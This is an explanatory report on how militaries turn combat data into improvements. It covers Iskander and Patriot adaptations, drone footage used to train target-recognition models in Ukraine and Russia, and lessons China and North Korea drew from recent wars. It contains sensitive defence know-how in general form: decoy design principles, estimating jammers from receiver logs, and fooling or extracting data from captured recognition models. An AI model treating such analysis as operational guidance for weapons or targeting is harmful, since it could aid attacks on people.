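The Iskander missile can release six small decoys, called 9B999s, from its base. They became publicly known in 2022, when people in Ukraine began finding them. Russia seems to have used them less for a time, possibly because the PAC-3's radar was good at telling them from the missile. Experts told RUSI that the decoys were now appearing more often.

Improved decoys would fit the reports of a software upgrade better than a steeper path would, because a steeper path needs little or no new software. To fool a PAC-3, a decoy would have to detect the narrow beam of the interceptor's radar and quickly send back a false echo. Its designers would probably need to know something about how the interceptor processes signals. RUSI compares such a decoy with Nulka, a Western decoy that protects ships from missiles and depends heavily on software.

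Of the three explanations, this one would be the strongest sign that Russia had collected data on Patriot, but it has the least evidence. RUSI found nothing concrete beyond the references to software. TWZ reproduces a March 2024 post about the wreckage of an upgraded Iskander that had a second Kometa antenna but no decoys, so at least some improved missiles flew without decoys.

Russia would also have had trouble getting the data. The interceptor's radar points at the incoming missile, and the debris usually falls on Ukrainian territory. A Russian missile could perhaps record the signal and transmit it before impact, but there is no public evidence that any has. In *Россия получила сигнатуры Patriot* (Kupnovitskaya, 2026), Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, a Ukrainian air force reserve officer, asserts that Russia has obtained Patriot's signatures. Other experts in the same article say the Iskander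 had most of its supposedly new features from the start.

### Larger salvos

RUSI is unconvinced by another possible explanation, that Russia is overwhelming Patriot by firing more missiles at once, sometimes from opposite directions. Many of the targets Iskanders hit were not under attack by other missiles at the same time, and Ukraine has faced large mixed attacks since the war began. Ballistic missiles are fairly easy to distinguish from drones and cruise missiles because they fly much higher and faster.

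RUSI adds that Ukraine seems to intercept a larger share of Iskanders when Russia fires more of them. This may be because Russia fires its largest salvos at Kyiv, where the defences are strongest, rather than because larger salvos are easier to stop.

An earlier statistical study supports RUSI's doubts. CSIS's *Breaking Down Russian Missile Salvos* covers September 2022 to October 2024 and finds that a weapon's speed and type predict interception much better than the number launched that day. The number of different models launched made no significant difference. But the data lacked exact launch times, so the researchers couldn't tell whether missiles had arrived together.

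Khrapchynskyi describes a simpler tactic, which Russia could use without altering the missile. Patriot's radar covers only a sector of the sky, and he says Russia plans routes around those sectors and divides its attacks between north and south. To do this, Russia needs to know where the radars are and which way they face, which is a kind of performance data.

### Updating Patriot

The defenders have tried to learn from the same attacks. Major General Borys Kremenetskyi, Ukraine's defence attaché in Washington, said on 7 November 2025 that Ukraine was working with Patriot's manufacturers, Lockheed Martin, which makes the PAC-3, and Raytheon, part of RTX, to help the system intercept the upgraded missiles. Roaten's *Ukraine works with RTX, Lockheed to update Patriot air defences* reports that Kremenetskyi blamed the changed trajectories for the fall in interceptions. Radar recordings of missiles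 that got through would be particularly useful, because engineers could test new prediction software on them.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a result. Khrapchynskyi says Patriot has had many upgrades during the war, but gives no before-and-after figures. NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports that Ukraine stopped only 26 of an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, or 8%, over 83 days from September to November 2026. Axe (2026), in *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?*, puts October's interception rate at 7%.

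Ukraine had run short of interceptors, so these figures don't show that the updates failed. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026), who reports to Congress on US support for Ukraine, had already described significant shortages of munitions against ballistic missiles between April and June. The war with Iran had used up large numbers of Patriot interceptors, and the Pentagon was delaying deliveries. President Zelenskyy said Ukraine was getting only 12 Patriot missiles a month, which is about 33 in 83 days. If Ukraine had fired only those, 26 interceptions would mean nearly 80% of them worked. It may well have fired others from stock, so the true share could be much lower.

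Results briefly improved when new interceptors arrived. Kharchenko (2026), in *Украинская ПВО вновь начала сбивать российские баллистические ракеты*, links fresh deliveries to a night in August 2026 when Ukraine reported shooting down seven Iskander-M or KN-23 missiles. One night is weak evidence, but it suggests that Patriot could still stop these missiles when it had enough interceptors.

New hardware will take longer. Lockheed Martin announced the PAC-3 Edge, an interceptor with a new seeker and motor, in October 2026. Tests should start in 2027, and the company expects the interceptor to be ready by 2031, according to Militarnyi's *Lockheed Martin Develops New PAC-3 Edge Interceptor to Counter Hypersonic Targets* (2026). n-tv's *US-Rüstungsfirma entwickelt neue Abfangrakete für Patriot-System* (2026) cites Russia's modified missiles as context. But Lockheed Martin developed the interceptor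 for a US Army programme with wider aims, so it isn't only a response to the Iskander.

### How Russian radar crews adapted

Russian air defence crews switch off their radars against HARM missiles, and this habit is easier to trace to the enemy's weapon than any change in Russian missiles is to Patriot. Ukraine briefly had some success with HARMs, which opened gaps in Russian defences. Ukrainian air force personnel told RUSI in March 2023 that the crews had adapted quickly, and that where defences were denser they shot the HARMs down.

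The crews were clearly responding to HARM when they switched off their radars, because they need radar to guide interceptors and turning it off makes little sense against other kinds of weapon. But they may not have needed to study HARM closely. North Vietnamese crews used the same tactic with Soviet-made radars in the 1960s against the Shrike, an earlier American missile.

Against ATACMS, Russian crews became more economical with interceptors from the S-400, Russia's most modern long-range air defence system in wide use. Firing too many at first was a reasonable way to deal with an unfamiliar missile. If each interceptor has an independent chance p of success, then n interceptors stop the target with probability

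1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each interceptor has a 50% chance of destroying an incoming missile, firing two gives a 75% chance and firing four gives 94%, but another four add only about 6 percentage points. A crew that doesn't know the chance for a single interceptor has reason to fire too many. Once it has seen enough results to estimate that chance, it can save interceptors for the next attack.

Experience with ATACMS could also have improved the system itself. An air defence network compares radar returns with a library of known objects. RUSI says Russian design bureaus are an integral part of operations and update systems as new threats appear. The first ATACMS strikes would have supplied good recordings for the library, and the captured guidance unit may have helped too. But RUSI attributes the greater efficiency to better integration between parts of the network, which would also have helped against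 other targets.

Some improvements had nothing to do with studying enemy weapons. In the first days of the invasion, Russian air defenders had orders to treat everything in the air as friendly, and Ukrainian drones and aircraft struck Russian columns. The air defences then switched to protecting important sites, and Ukrainian aircraft losses rose immediately. Someone looking only at the loss figures might have concluded that Russia had found a technical weakness in Ukraine's aircraft.

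### Which records would settle the question

To test whether chance explains the fall in Patriot's interception rate, researchers would need to know, for every attack, how many missiles were aimed at each place and whether a loaded battery could have engaged them. CSIS notes that public data lack precise launch and target locations, and usually launch times, so attacks cannot be matched with the weather either. The record has since worsened because Ukraine's air force did not disclose how many ballistic and hypersonic missiles Russia launched in autumn 2026. The total of 331 is an outside group's estimate.

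Patriot's logs would show how many interceptors of each type the crew fired, where they passed the target and whether they were following a decoy. If the share of interceptors that hit stayed the same while the national interception rate fell, the cause would probably be shortages or a change of targets. Radar tracks from before and after spring 2025 would show whether the missiles turned harder or dived more steeply, and whether they did so at the same range as before.

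Investigators could use wreckage to work out when the missile itself changed. They would need to compare the decoys and guidance software of missiles with different production dates, including some made before Patriot first intercepted a Kinzhal in May 2023. Even if they found new software, they would not know why Russia had written it, since engineers might have planned the change for years. To find out, they would need Russian test reports or orders that cite particular Patriot engagements. Such documents do sometimes get out, and RUSI has obtained non-public files from Russian arms companies.

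## How do battlefield recordings become training data for military AI?

Engineers use wreckage and radar logs mainly to work out why a weapon failed. They can also use drone video to train software that recognises the enemy's equipment. Ukraine and Russia both collect footage for this purpose, and in 2026 Ukraine began letting allies train models on its recordings. How much the recordings improve accuracy is much less clear, because the most prominent figures come from officials and developers who don't explain how they got them.

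### From a frame of video to a fielded model

Suppose a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone films a Russian tank parked beside some trees. At 30 frames per second, a 20-minute flight produces 36,000 frames. Most show nothing useful, and frames a fraction of a second apart are almost identical, so developers pick perhaps a hundred that show the tank from different heights and angles. They also need frames with no tank in them, so that the model learns to ignore tractors, wrecks and any enemy decoys.

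A person then draws a box around the tank in each frame and labels it. Avengers Labs, one of the Ukrainian defence ministry's two training platforms, has 5 million labelled frames. At 30 seconds per frame, labelling them all would take one person more than 20 years of full-time work, yet they would make only 46 hours of continuous video. An existing model can speed up the work by drawing initial boxes for people to correct. But it will miss the vehicles it recognises poorly, which would be the most useful ones to add to the training data.

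Training usually starts with a detector already trained on ordinary photographs. A program compares the boxes the detector produces with the ones people drew, adjusts the detector's weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over the whole dataset.

The developers then test the model on footage it hasn't seen. This footage should come from separate flights, because a model can do well on a near-copy of a training picture without having learned much about tanks. A useful test counts both misses and false alarms. If the footage shows 100 vehicles and the model draws 90 boxes, 70 of them around vehicles, it has found 70% of the vehicles and 22% of its alarms are false. The developers could find more vehicles by lowering the confidence score required for an alarm, but they would also get more false alarms.

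To run on a drone, the model has to fit on a small computer such as the Jetson Orin. Developers often shrink it by storing the weights less precisely. This can reduce its accuracy somewhat, so they should test it again on the drone itself. The camera's view also varies with the type of drone. A reconnaissance drone films a tank from high above, while an attack drone dives at it, so the tank grows from a few pixels to most of the picture within seconds.

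New footage from the front is a biased sample that tends to overrepresent easier attacks. An attack drone destroys itself, so developers get only the video it transmitted. If jamming cuts the link, they lose the final approach, which is the part the drone had to fly by itself. Another drone may film the strike from above, but its footage can't show the view from the attacking drone's camera.

### Why real pictures are scarce

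An army can't photograph the enemy's tanks from every angle on a training ground, as it can its own. Before a war it may have little more than satellite pictures and parade photographs taken from the ground in good light. A drone films the same tank from above, through a cheap camera, perhaps in fog. Some of the most valuable targets, such as air defence radars, are also few and well hidden.

A large dataset can still contain too few pictures for a particular job. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian military technology group, told the American think tank CEPA that a company building an interceptor for Shahed drones needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds from different angles and has no use for pictures of tanks or trenches.

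Developers can fill some of the gaps with synthetic images. They place a 3D model of a weapon in a simulated landscape and generate as many pictures as they need. The software sets the weapon's position in each picture, so it can draw the boxes automatically. A teardown can supply the 3D model, and Ukraine has published a 3D model of Russia's S-71K missile.

Synthetic images are usually cleaner than real ones, and a model may come to rely on sharp edges or uniform lighting that real drone footage lacks. Developers can also simulate only what they already know about. If Russian crews weld a new kind of cage onto their tanks, someone has to photograph it before developers can simulate it. Synthetic images are therefore most useful early in training, and developers still need real footage for the final stage and for testing.

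### What Ukraine has built

The Brave1 Dataroom opened in January 2026 to help interceptor drones find and destroy other drones by themselves. It runs on software from the American company Palantir and started with visual and thermal images of aerial targets such as Shaheds, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. Developers have to pass a security check. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Opens AI Dataroom With Real Battlefield Data for Defense Companies* reports that more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access by 11 June.

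Avengers Labs covers targets on the ground and in the air. The team behind it also created DELTA, which Ukrainian units use to share drone video and plan operations. Most of Avengers Labs' frames come from DELTA, so Ukraine gets much of its training data from a system its soldiers already use. Software trained on these frames processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

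Ukraine opened the data to other countries in stages. On 12 March 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced that allies could train drone software on it (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). He described the collection as millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights. Ukraine announced a partnership with Germany in April (Antoniuk, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, 2026).

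| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Data |
|---|---|---|
| January | Ukrainian developers | Brave1 Dataroom |
| March | Allies in general, subject to agreement | Millions of labelled frames |
| April | Germany | DELTA and other systems |
| August | Britain | Avengers Labs |
| November | Denmark | Avengers Labs |

Britain signed its agreement on 24 August. The first pilot project turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect intruders at military bases, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. The project uses Ukrainian data. Pictures of tanks seem unlikely to help with this task, so the data may include other kinds of recordings. A second project concerns low-power AI chips for drones and robots. Britain is also considering using the data to identify targets, according to a defence source quoted in *UK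 considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026). In September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the data, especially for drones that have lost their radio link or satellite navigation.

Denmark's access is less certain. Nordic Defence Sector's *Denmark gains access to Ukraine’s Avengers Labs AI platform* (2026) describes an agreement that gives Danish forces direct access to the 5 million frames. But Singsit's *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access* (2026) calls the document a letter of intent, which normally means the details have yet to be agreed.

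Hale (2026) reports in *Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* that Enabled Intelligence, an American company, is getting 500,000 hours of video from the war and plans to use it to train models for drone swarms. At 30 frames per second, that is 54 billion frames, or about 10,800 for every labelled frame in Avengers Labs. People could label only a tiny fraction of them, so the collection's value depends heavily on which frames the company picks.

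### Training on data that stays in Ukraine

A foreign company that uses Avengers Labs trains its model on the pictures inside a secure perimeter and can't download them. The ministry first checks the company's owners and managers for ties to Russia. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine also removes identifying details and delays the data's release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. The company presumably leaves with the trained weights, since it couldn't put the model on a drone without them.

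This protects the pictures well. A small version of the public detector YOLOv5 has about 7 million weights and takes up roughly 14 megabytes. For a dataset of 5 million frames, that is less than 3 bytes per frame, far too little to store the pictures. A model can memorise a few unusual pictures, but nobody could reconstruct the dataset from it. A thief would therefore get much less from a partner company than from Kyiv.

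If Russia captured a British drone carrying a model trained on Ukrainian footage, it would have white-box access to the model and could look for disguises that fool it without seeing the footage itself. Models that several countries train on the same pictures may also share some weaknesses, so a disguise that works against one could work against others. And the secure perimeter around the footage doesn't stop an authorised employee from remembering or photographing what is on the screen.

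Federated training is another way to avoid moving the pictures. Each unit trains its own copy of a model on its own footage and sends only the resulting weights to a central computer, which averages them:

new weight = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Here w is the value a unit found for one weight, and n is the number of frames it trained on. If one unit trained on 3,000 frames and got 0.8, and another trained on 1,000 frames and got 0.4, the shared model uses 0.7. The units then receive the shared model and continue training.

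Federated training could suit an army with poor communications, because a small model takes far less time to send than hours of video. Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, reports that militaries are increasingly considering learning from the battlefield in real time. But each unit still needs someone to label its footage. Federated training also doesn't guarantee secrecy. In experiments, researchers have reconstructed training pictures from the changes to the model's weights, especially when each change drew on only a few pictures.

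### What Russia collects

Russia began collecting drone footage centrally in mid-2025, as far as public accounts show. Andrei Belousov, the defence minister, ordered a single database of the losses that Russian drones inflict, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. In a ministry video from that August, staff showed him software that gathers operators' reports and links each pilot's footage to a personal number. Instructors use the software to track pilots' progress, and all the stored material goes into datasets for training AI. CSIS considers the video most likely part of a propaganda effort, so it doesn't show how well the system works.

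A Russian colonel said that his country's forces hit about 300 targets a day, so one usable recording of each would add about 110,000 a year to the database. But successful strikes alone would make a poor training set, because a detector also needs pictures of things it should ignore. Russia may also have started late. Russian military scholars admitted in early 2025 that their country was 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones, and Ukraine gets most of its frames from one such system, DELTA.

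The Rubicon centre, which Belousov set up in August 2024, is the Russian organisation best placed to turn footage into software. It develops drones, trains crews and fights. One of its departments has groups for computer vision, AI, software, field testing and reverse engineering, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026). Its combat units deal directly with manufacturers, both to get equipment and to report back on it, which shortens the time between a failure at the front and a new version. Rubicon therefore has the staff to train recognition models, but this doesn't show that it has fielded any.

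Rubicon has also grown from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 in spring 2026. Most of the new staff are in combat units, and only about 270 people work in its seven departments, including research. The centre has lowered its recruitment standards, and there have been several attempts to cut back or remove its research arm.

Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026) argue in *The Evolution of Russia’s Precision Strike*, a RUSI study, that Rubicon's methods may outlast its drones. Its crews look for the strong radio signals of drone antennas to find hidden Ukrainian drone teams, then attack the teams, their radars and their jammers. Russian officers and academics try to turn such experience into general lessons in military journals, sometimes citing interviews with soldiers. They debate, for example, whether drone brigades still need artillery and how troops can advance under constant observation.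 People have to read, debate and teach these tactical lessons. RUSI found no agreed answer on how to advance, and it is uncertain how far the fighting units accept the theories.

Russia also has a product, Mushtra-E from the drone maker Kronshtadt, that takes in footage, checks it, retrains the recognition model and loads the updated model onto the drone. One version, for units in the field, accepts only data from the user's own drones, so the footage never goes to an outside company, according to CSIS. This also makes it harder for an enemy to insert false data, but a single unit has far less footage than a national collection. CSIS describes what Kronshtadt says the system can do, and the company's claims about AI in its Orion drone went well beyond what Ukrainian specialists found in the wreckage.

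### How much do the data help?

Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, expects the side that has more data and understands it better to gain the advantage (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*). His prediction is plausible, but the public figures don't show how large the advantage is.

The ministry says the software detects 70% of enemy targets, but it gives no false alarm rate, and it is unclear what the 70% is a share of. Nobody knows how many well-hidden vehicles both the software and the human analysts missed. The figure also depends on whether the software has to find a vehicle in every frame or only once. If each frame gave an independent 10% chance of finding a tank, the software would find it at least once in 12 frames about 72% of the time. Consecutive frames look alike, so the real gain from extra frames would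 be smaller, but a modest detector could still score well if it only had to find each vehicle once.

In *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine also says that data from the Dataroom significantly improve accuracy, but it gives no figures. It mentions a company whose technology can automate 95% of the interception process, but that percentage doesn't measure how often the technology hits the target.

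Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote in March 2025 that AI guidance can often reduce the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). That would imply that each drone's chance of success rises from about 12% to between 50% and 100%.

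Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite a pro-Ukrainian source whose figures suggest a smaller gain. The source found that 43% of missions with first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by live video, ended in a hit, an average of 2.3 drones per hit. Jamming caused 31% of the missions to fail. If AI guidance had turned all of those failures into hits, the rate would have been 74%, or about 1.4 drones per hit. The two sets of figures may measure different things, since destroying a tank can take several hits.

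Neither comparison isolates the effect of the data. A drone that can finish its attack after losing the radio link will hit more often even with a mediocre detector. To measure what battlefield footage adds, developers would have to train the same detector with and without it and test both versions on the same later flights. Project SCOUT made a similar comparison, but only for one small commercial drone.

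A field trial would be better still. Crews could receive drones with the old or the new model at random, without knowing which. The trial would need about 390 missions with each model to be likely to detect a rise in the hit rate from 43% to 53%. The two armies launch thousands of drones a day, so Ukraine could run such a trial quickly and may well have done so in secret.

### How the data age

Russian crews often add cages, improvised armour or camouflage to their vehicles, and a model trained on older pictures may then fail to recognise a tank, as CEPA points out. A detector learns to identify tanks by features such as the outline of the turret and the length of the gun, but a cage can hide the turret completely and make the vehicle look more like a shed from above.

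Suppose a model finds 90% of ordinary tanks but only 40% of tanks with cages. If a tenth of the tanks have cages, it finds 85% of them overall. If nine-tenths have cages, the same model finds only 45%. Developers who tested it on old footage would still measure 85%, so they have to update the test footage as well as the training footage.

New paint on a vehicle can mislead a model that uses an ordinary camera but may make little difference to one that uses a thermal camera. Snow changes the background behind every vehicle. When the enemy attacks with small groups of infantry instead of columns of armour, as Russian forces increasingly did in 2024, a model that finds tanks as well as ever can still become much less useful. The Institute for the Study of War noted in 2025 that people still had to modify and retrain drones' models for new or complex environments.

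Old frames are still partly useful, because a tank with a cage still has tracks and a hull, and crews may remove the cage later. Developers therefore usually add new frames to the old ones instead of starting again. But someone first has to recognize the caged tanks in the new video, and the existing model won't help much with that.

Ukraine releases the data to allies after a delay, which puts them at a further disadvantage. A British company may therefore be training on pictures of tanks whose crews have since added cages. If Britain then stored the finished drones, their models would become more outdated until someone retrained them.

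## What do countries outside the fighting learn from it?

A country can learn from a war without fighting in it, by watching or by hearing from customers how the weapons it sold them performed. China did some of both during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used many of the weapons that China would face in a war over Taiwan. They reported striking more than 12,300 targets by 2 April, according to Fulcrum's *US War Against Iran Gives Beijing Intelligence Dividend*, so China had a lot to watch. It is much less certain how much China recorded or what it has done with the recordings.

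### What Chinese companies and researchers published

MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou, uses AI to identify ships, aircraft and missile defences in satellite pictures, and combines the results with public flight and shipping data. As American forces gathered before the war, pictures credited to the company showed the voyages of two aircraft carrier groups and the number and type of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*. MizarVision holds a certificate that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), require of their suppliers, though it isn't part of the PLA.

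Some of the pictures appear to come from Western satellite companies, though one, Vantor, says it does not sell to Chinese customers. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute understands that MizarVision buys many pictures from the operators of China's Jilin satellites.

Pictures of a base before and after an attack show what got through the defences and how far it landed from its likely target. This makes them more useful than pictures of parked aircraft, which show where an enemy's weapons are but little about how well they work. The Financial Times reported, from leaked Iranian documents, that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used a Chinese-built satellite to view American bases before and after drone strikes. China denied the report, according to *Enabling Iran* (2026), a timeline by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress.

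In May 2026 the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies over satellite pictures. The U.S. Department of State's *Disrupting Iran’s Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026) accuses MizarVision of publishing pictures of American military activity, The Earth Eye of supplying pictures to Iran, and Chang Guang of taking pictures that Iran had requested.

Some Chinese companies probably exaggerate what they can do. Jing'an Technology said it had tracked American B-2 stealth bombers and recorded their crews talking, then deleted the recording. The research firm Kharon, cited by Asia Times, concluded that the audio probably came from public aviation channels and that the company had based the routes on earlier missions.

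Chinese military researchers have also written openly about the war, and Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* reviews their articles. Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei of the PLA's Academy of Military Science stress attacks on the networks that connect an enemy's weapons, and Iran's use of cheap drones to exhaust expensive interceptors. Their colleague Kuang Lasheng argues that AI sped up American targeting only because years of spying, interception and rehearsal had supplied it with data. He warns that even a powerful algorithm is of little use if its information is outdated.

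Kuang's argument also implies that a military could attack an enemy's AI by feeding it stale or false data. Before the war, the PLA was already working on tactics against opponents' algorithms, data and computing capacity, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Security and Foreign Affairs (Year in Review)* (2025). Tye Graham, who wrote the Breaking Defense article, cautions that the researchers' publications don't prove the PLA has changed its doctrine or purchases.

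Some of the most useful information was public, and a planner in Beijing could get it from news reports. Fulcrum reports that the United States fired over 400 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the first 72 hours, about 10% of its stock. In the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the United States also used an estimated 100 to 150 interceptors from THAAD, its system for stopping ballistic missiles at high altitude. American factories make 96 of these interceptors a year, so replacing them would take between 12 and 19 months.

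### Did China record American signatures?

Several commentators say that China used the war to collect the signatures of American aircraft. Amir Husain, an American technology entrepreneur quoted in The Jerusalem Post, says this included images at several wavelengths, intercepted signals and live data on the F-35 and F-22 stealth fighters. Nadia Helmy, whose article Asia Times summarises, also mentions radar signatures. Neither account includes evidence that China collected this data, but it is plausible because China has a strong motive and many satellites, and American intelligence agencies constantly do the same to others.

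A ship or satellite could record an aircraft's own radio and radar transmissions from far away, without Iran's help. The echo that a stealth aircraft returns to a radar is much fainter, and doubling the distance cuts its strength to a sixteenth, so the best recordings would come from Iranian radars near the aircraft's route. But Israel and the United States had destroyed much of Iran's air defence network in June 2025, and the surviving radars faced jamming.

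Recordings of radar echoes from stealth aircraft in combat would be valuable because these aircraft often carry reflectors in peacetime to hide how small their real echo is. But Iran would have to share the recordings, and there is no public evidence that it has.

Husain also calls the war a "dataset goldmine" for China and expects the data to go into models that detect and classify threats, but he names no dataset, model or test. MizarVision's product suggests that Chinese software can already recognise American aircraft from above. That wouldn't help a missile much, because a missile has to recognise an aircraft in flight, from the side or behind, often in infrared. The labels MizarVision's software produces also add little as training data unless people check them, since the model would otherwise be trained on its own predictions.

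A Chinese research paper that described training data from the war would be good evidence for Husain's claim. So would software from a captured weapon, like the list of target categories that Ukrainian experts found in the Molniya drone, but Husain doesn't cite either kind of evidence.

### What BeiDou could tell China

BeiDou is China's equivalent of GPS. *China-Iran Fact Sheet* (Ayres, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that China gave Iran full military access to it in 2021, but that it is unclear how far Iran's forces rely on it. In July 2025, a month after the 12-day war, an Iranian deputy communications minister was still describing BeiDou as one possible alternative to GPS. He also confirmed that Iran had jammed GPS on its own territory during the war, according to *Adversary Entente Task Force Update, August 6, 2025* (Campa, Hird and colleagues, 2025). The jamming would have given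 Iran's forces a good reason to use another system.

In March 2026 Alain Juillet, a former French intelligence director, inferred from Iran's much more accurate targeting that it probably had access to BeiDou. Al Jazeera reported this alongside a claim that BeiDou filters out interference. In RNT Foundation's *Bogus claim in Al Jazeera* (2026), Todd Humphreys, a navigation specialist at the University of Texas, responded that BeiDou is subject to the same physics as other systems and that the United States can do a lot to interfere with it. He said he wouldn't be surprised if Iran's weapons used BeiDou, whose open signal anyone can receive, but access to the military codes would surprise him more. His view is hard to reconcile with the "full military access" that Ayres and colleagues describe.

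Robert Tollast, a RUSI analyst quoted in The National's *Iran relies on Chinese and Russian tech to give drones 'pinpoint accuracy'* (2026), says that Iran can now hit within metres of a target and that its alliance with Russia has considerably helped its military development. Iran's accuracy could have improved for other reasons, such as better antennas or more recent pictures of the targets.

Even if Iranian weapons use BeiDou, China learns almost nothing from the satellites themselves. A navigation receiver only receives signals, so the satellites' operator can't tell which drones are using them, where the drones are or whether jamming has cut them off. BeiDou's short-message service could be an exception, because a terminal that sends a message can reveal its position to the operator. There is no public sign that Iranian weapons use the service, however, and transmitting could also reveal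 a drone to the enemy.

China could learn much more if Iran shared the logs that receivers keep. A log typically records the time, the calculated position, the satellites in use and the ratio of each signal to the background noise. If the satellite's signal stays constant and the antenna cancels none of the jamming, then

jamming ÷ normal noise = (normal ratio ÷ measured ratio) − 1

If a drone's signal-to-noise ratio falls to a hundredth of its normal value, the jamming is 99 times as strong as the normal noise. If a second drone recorded a quarter as much jamming, it was probably about twice as far from the jammer. With enough such readings, Chinese engineers could estimate the jammer's position and power. They could also see which BeiDou frequencies it covered, and whether GPS failed earlier on the same flight.

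Logs would also help with spoofing, because a sudden jump in position, or signals that are all suspiciously strong, would show when the receiver began following false signals. If a receiver for the encrypted signal also gave wrong positions, the cause may have been a rebroadcast of the real signal.

The logs would be least complete when they would be most useful, because strong jamming leaves gaps in the recorded positions and an attack drone's log is lost on impact unless the drone has already transmitted it. A navigation log also doesn't record whether the drone hit its target or how it used its camera to choose one, so the log would help China improve BeiDou receivers but not train recognition models.

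### What North Korea learned from the KN-23

A supplier knows how its weapon is supposed to behave and can change the next batch. It may not be able to imitate a real enemy in tests at home, so a customer's use of the weapon in war can expose faults that those tests missed.

In late 2023, Russia began firing North Korean KN-23 ballistic missiles, which resemble its own Iskander, and related KN-24s at Ukraine. The earlier missiles landed 1 to 3 km from their targets, but more than 20 fired from late December 2024 landed within 50 to 100 metres, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine sees marked improvement in accuracy of Russia's North Korean missiles* (2025). Reuters relied on two senior Ukrainian sources and could not verify their assessment. The table adds figures from 38 North's *The KN-23 Goes to War* (2026).

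| Period | Reported accuracy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in North Korea | 35 to 90 m | French study of craters, January 2023 |
| Up to February 2024 | Two of 24 missiles "relatively accurate" | Ukraine's prosecutor general |
| Before late December 2024 | 1 to 3 km, or 500 to 1,500 m | Ukrainian military source; head of Ukrainian military intelligence |
| Late December 2024 to January 2025 | 50 to 100 m | Two senior Ukrainian sources |
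| July 2026 | 1 to 5 m | Several unnamed Ukrainian sources |

The change matters a great deal to anyone near the target. If half of the missiles land within the stated error and the misses scatter evenly in all directions, about one missile in 2,300 would land within 50 metres of its target with an error of 2 km, compared with about one in four with an error of 75 metres.

Ukrainian analysts estimated each missile's error by measuring the distance from its crater to the presumed target. This could make the missiles look more accurate than they were, because a city has many possible targets and analysts may pick one close to the crater. But if they used the same method throughout, this bias can't explain an improvement of at least tenfold. The figure of 1 to 5 metres is more doubtful, because a missile that accurate would need a seeker to guide its final approach, and nobody has reported finding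 one.

According to 38 North, Ukrainian jamming had cut the missile off from satellite navigation, and Russia helped North Korea overcome the jamming. The later error is close to the French estimate, made before Russia received any of the missiles, so Russia may have restored the missile's accuracy rather than improved it. North Korea would still have gained resistance to jamming, which it would have been unlikely to develop through tests without an enemy jammer. The analysts who examined the debris saw no change in design, but very little debris was left.

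Ukrainian prosecutors also said that about half of the North Korean missiles fired up to late February 2024 went off course and exploded in the air. All 19 KN-23s launched in North Korea between May 2019 and November 2024 apparently reached the ground. If half of such missiles failed on their own, the chance of 19 successes in a row would be about one in 520,000. Inexperienced Russian crews, jamming or Patriot interceptions could explain the difference.

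How the information got back to North Korea is unclear. *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), a report by the 11-country Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, says Russia provided "data feedback" that improved the missiles' guidance, and attributes this to one unnamed member. 38 North notes that wording attributed to a member of the group matches an earlier statement by the head of Ukrainian military intelligence, so the two accounts may not be independent.

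38 North doubts the claim that Russian specialists analysed measurements transmitted by every missile in flight. Combat missiles seldom carry the equipment for this, which takes up space and transmits a signal the enemy could track. North Korea may have learned more from people returning home. It reportedly had its own missile launch unit in Russia from November 2023 to December 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence said in August 2026 that another was on its way. The crews could learn to hide launchers and move them before a counterattack, which they could not learn from studying debris.

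### Chinese weapons in Pakistan and Iran

China supplied about 82% of Pakistan's arms imports from 2019 to 2023. When Pakistan fought India from 7 to 10 May 2025, its forces used China's J-10 fighter, PL-15 air-to-air missile and HQ-9 air defence system. According to the US-China commission's 2025 review, this was their first use in active combat. Pakistan reportedly shot down three Indian military aircraft, though perhaps not all were French-made Rafales. Chinese embassies then used the fighting to advertise the weapons.

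The commission says the fighting gave the PLA valuable data, but it doesn't show what Pakistan passed on. The most useful data would be the fighters' radar records and a record of each missile launch, including the range, whether the missile stayed locked on and whether the target was jamming. With only a few kills in four days, even complete records would be weak evidence of how often a PL-15 hits. India also learned from the fighting, because debris from PL-15s fell on its territory.

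The Indian army claimed that China also gave Pakistan "live inputs" on Indian positions. Pakistan denied this, and China neither confirmed nor denied it.

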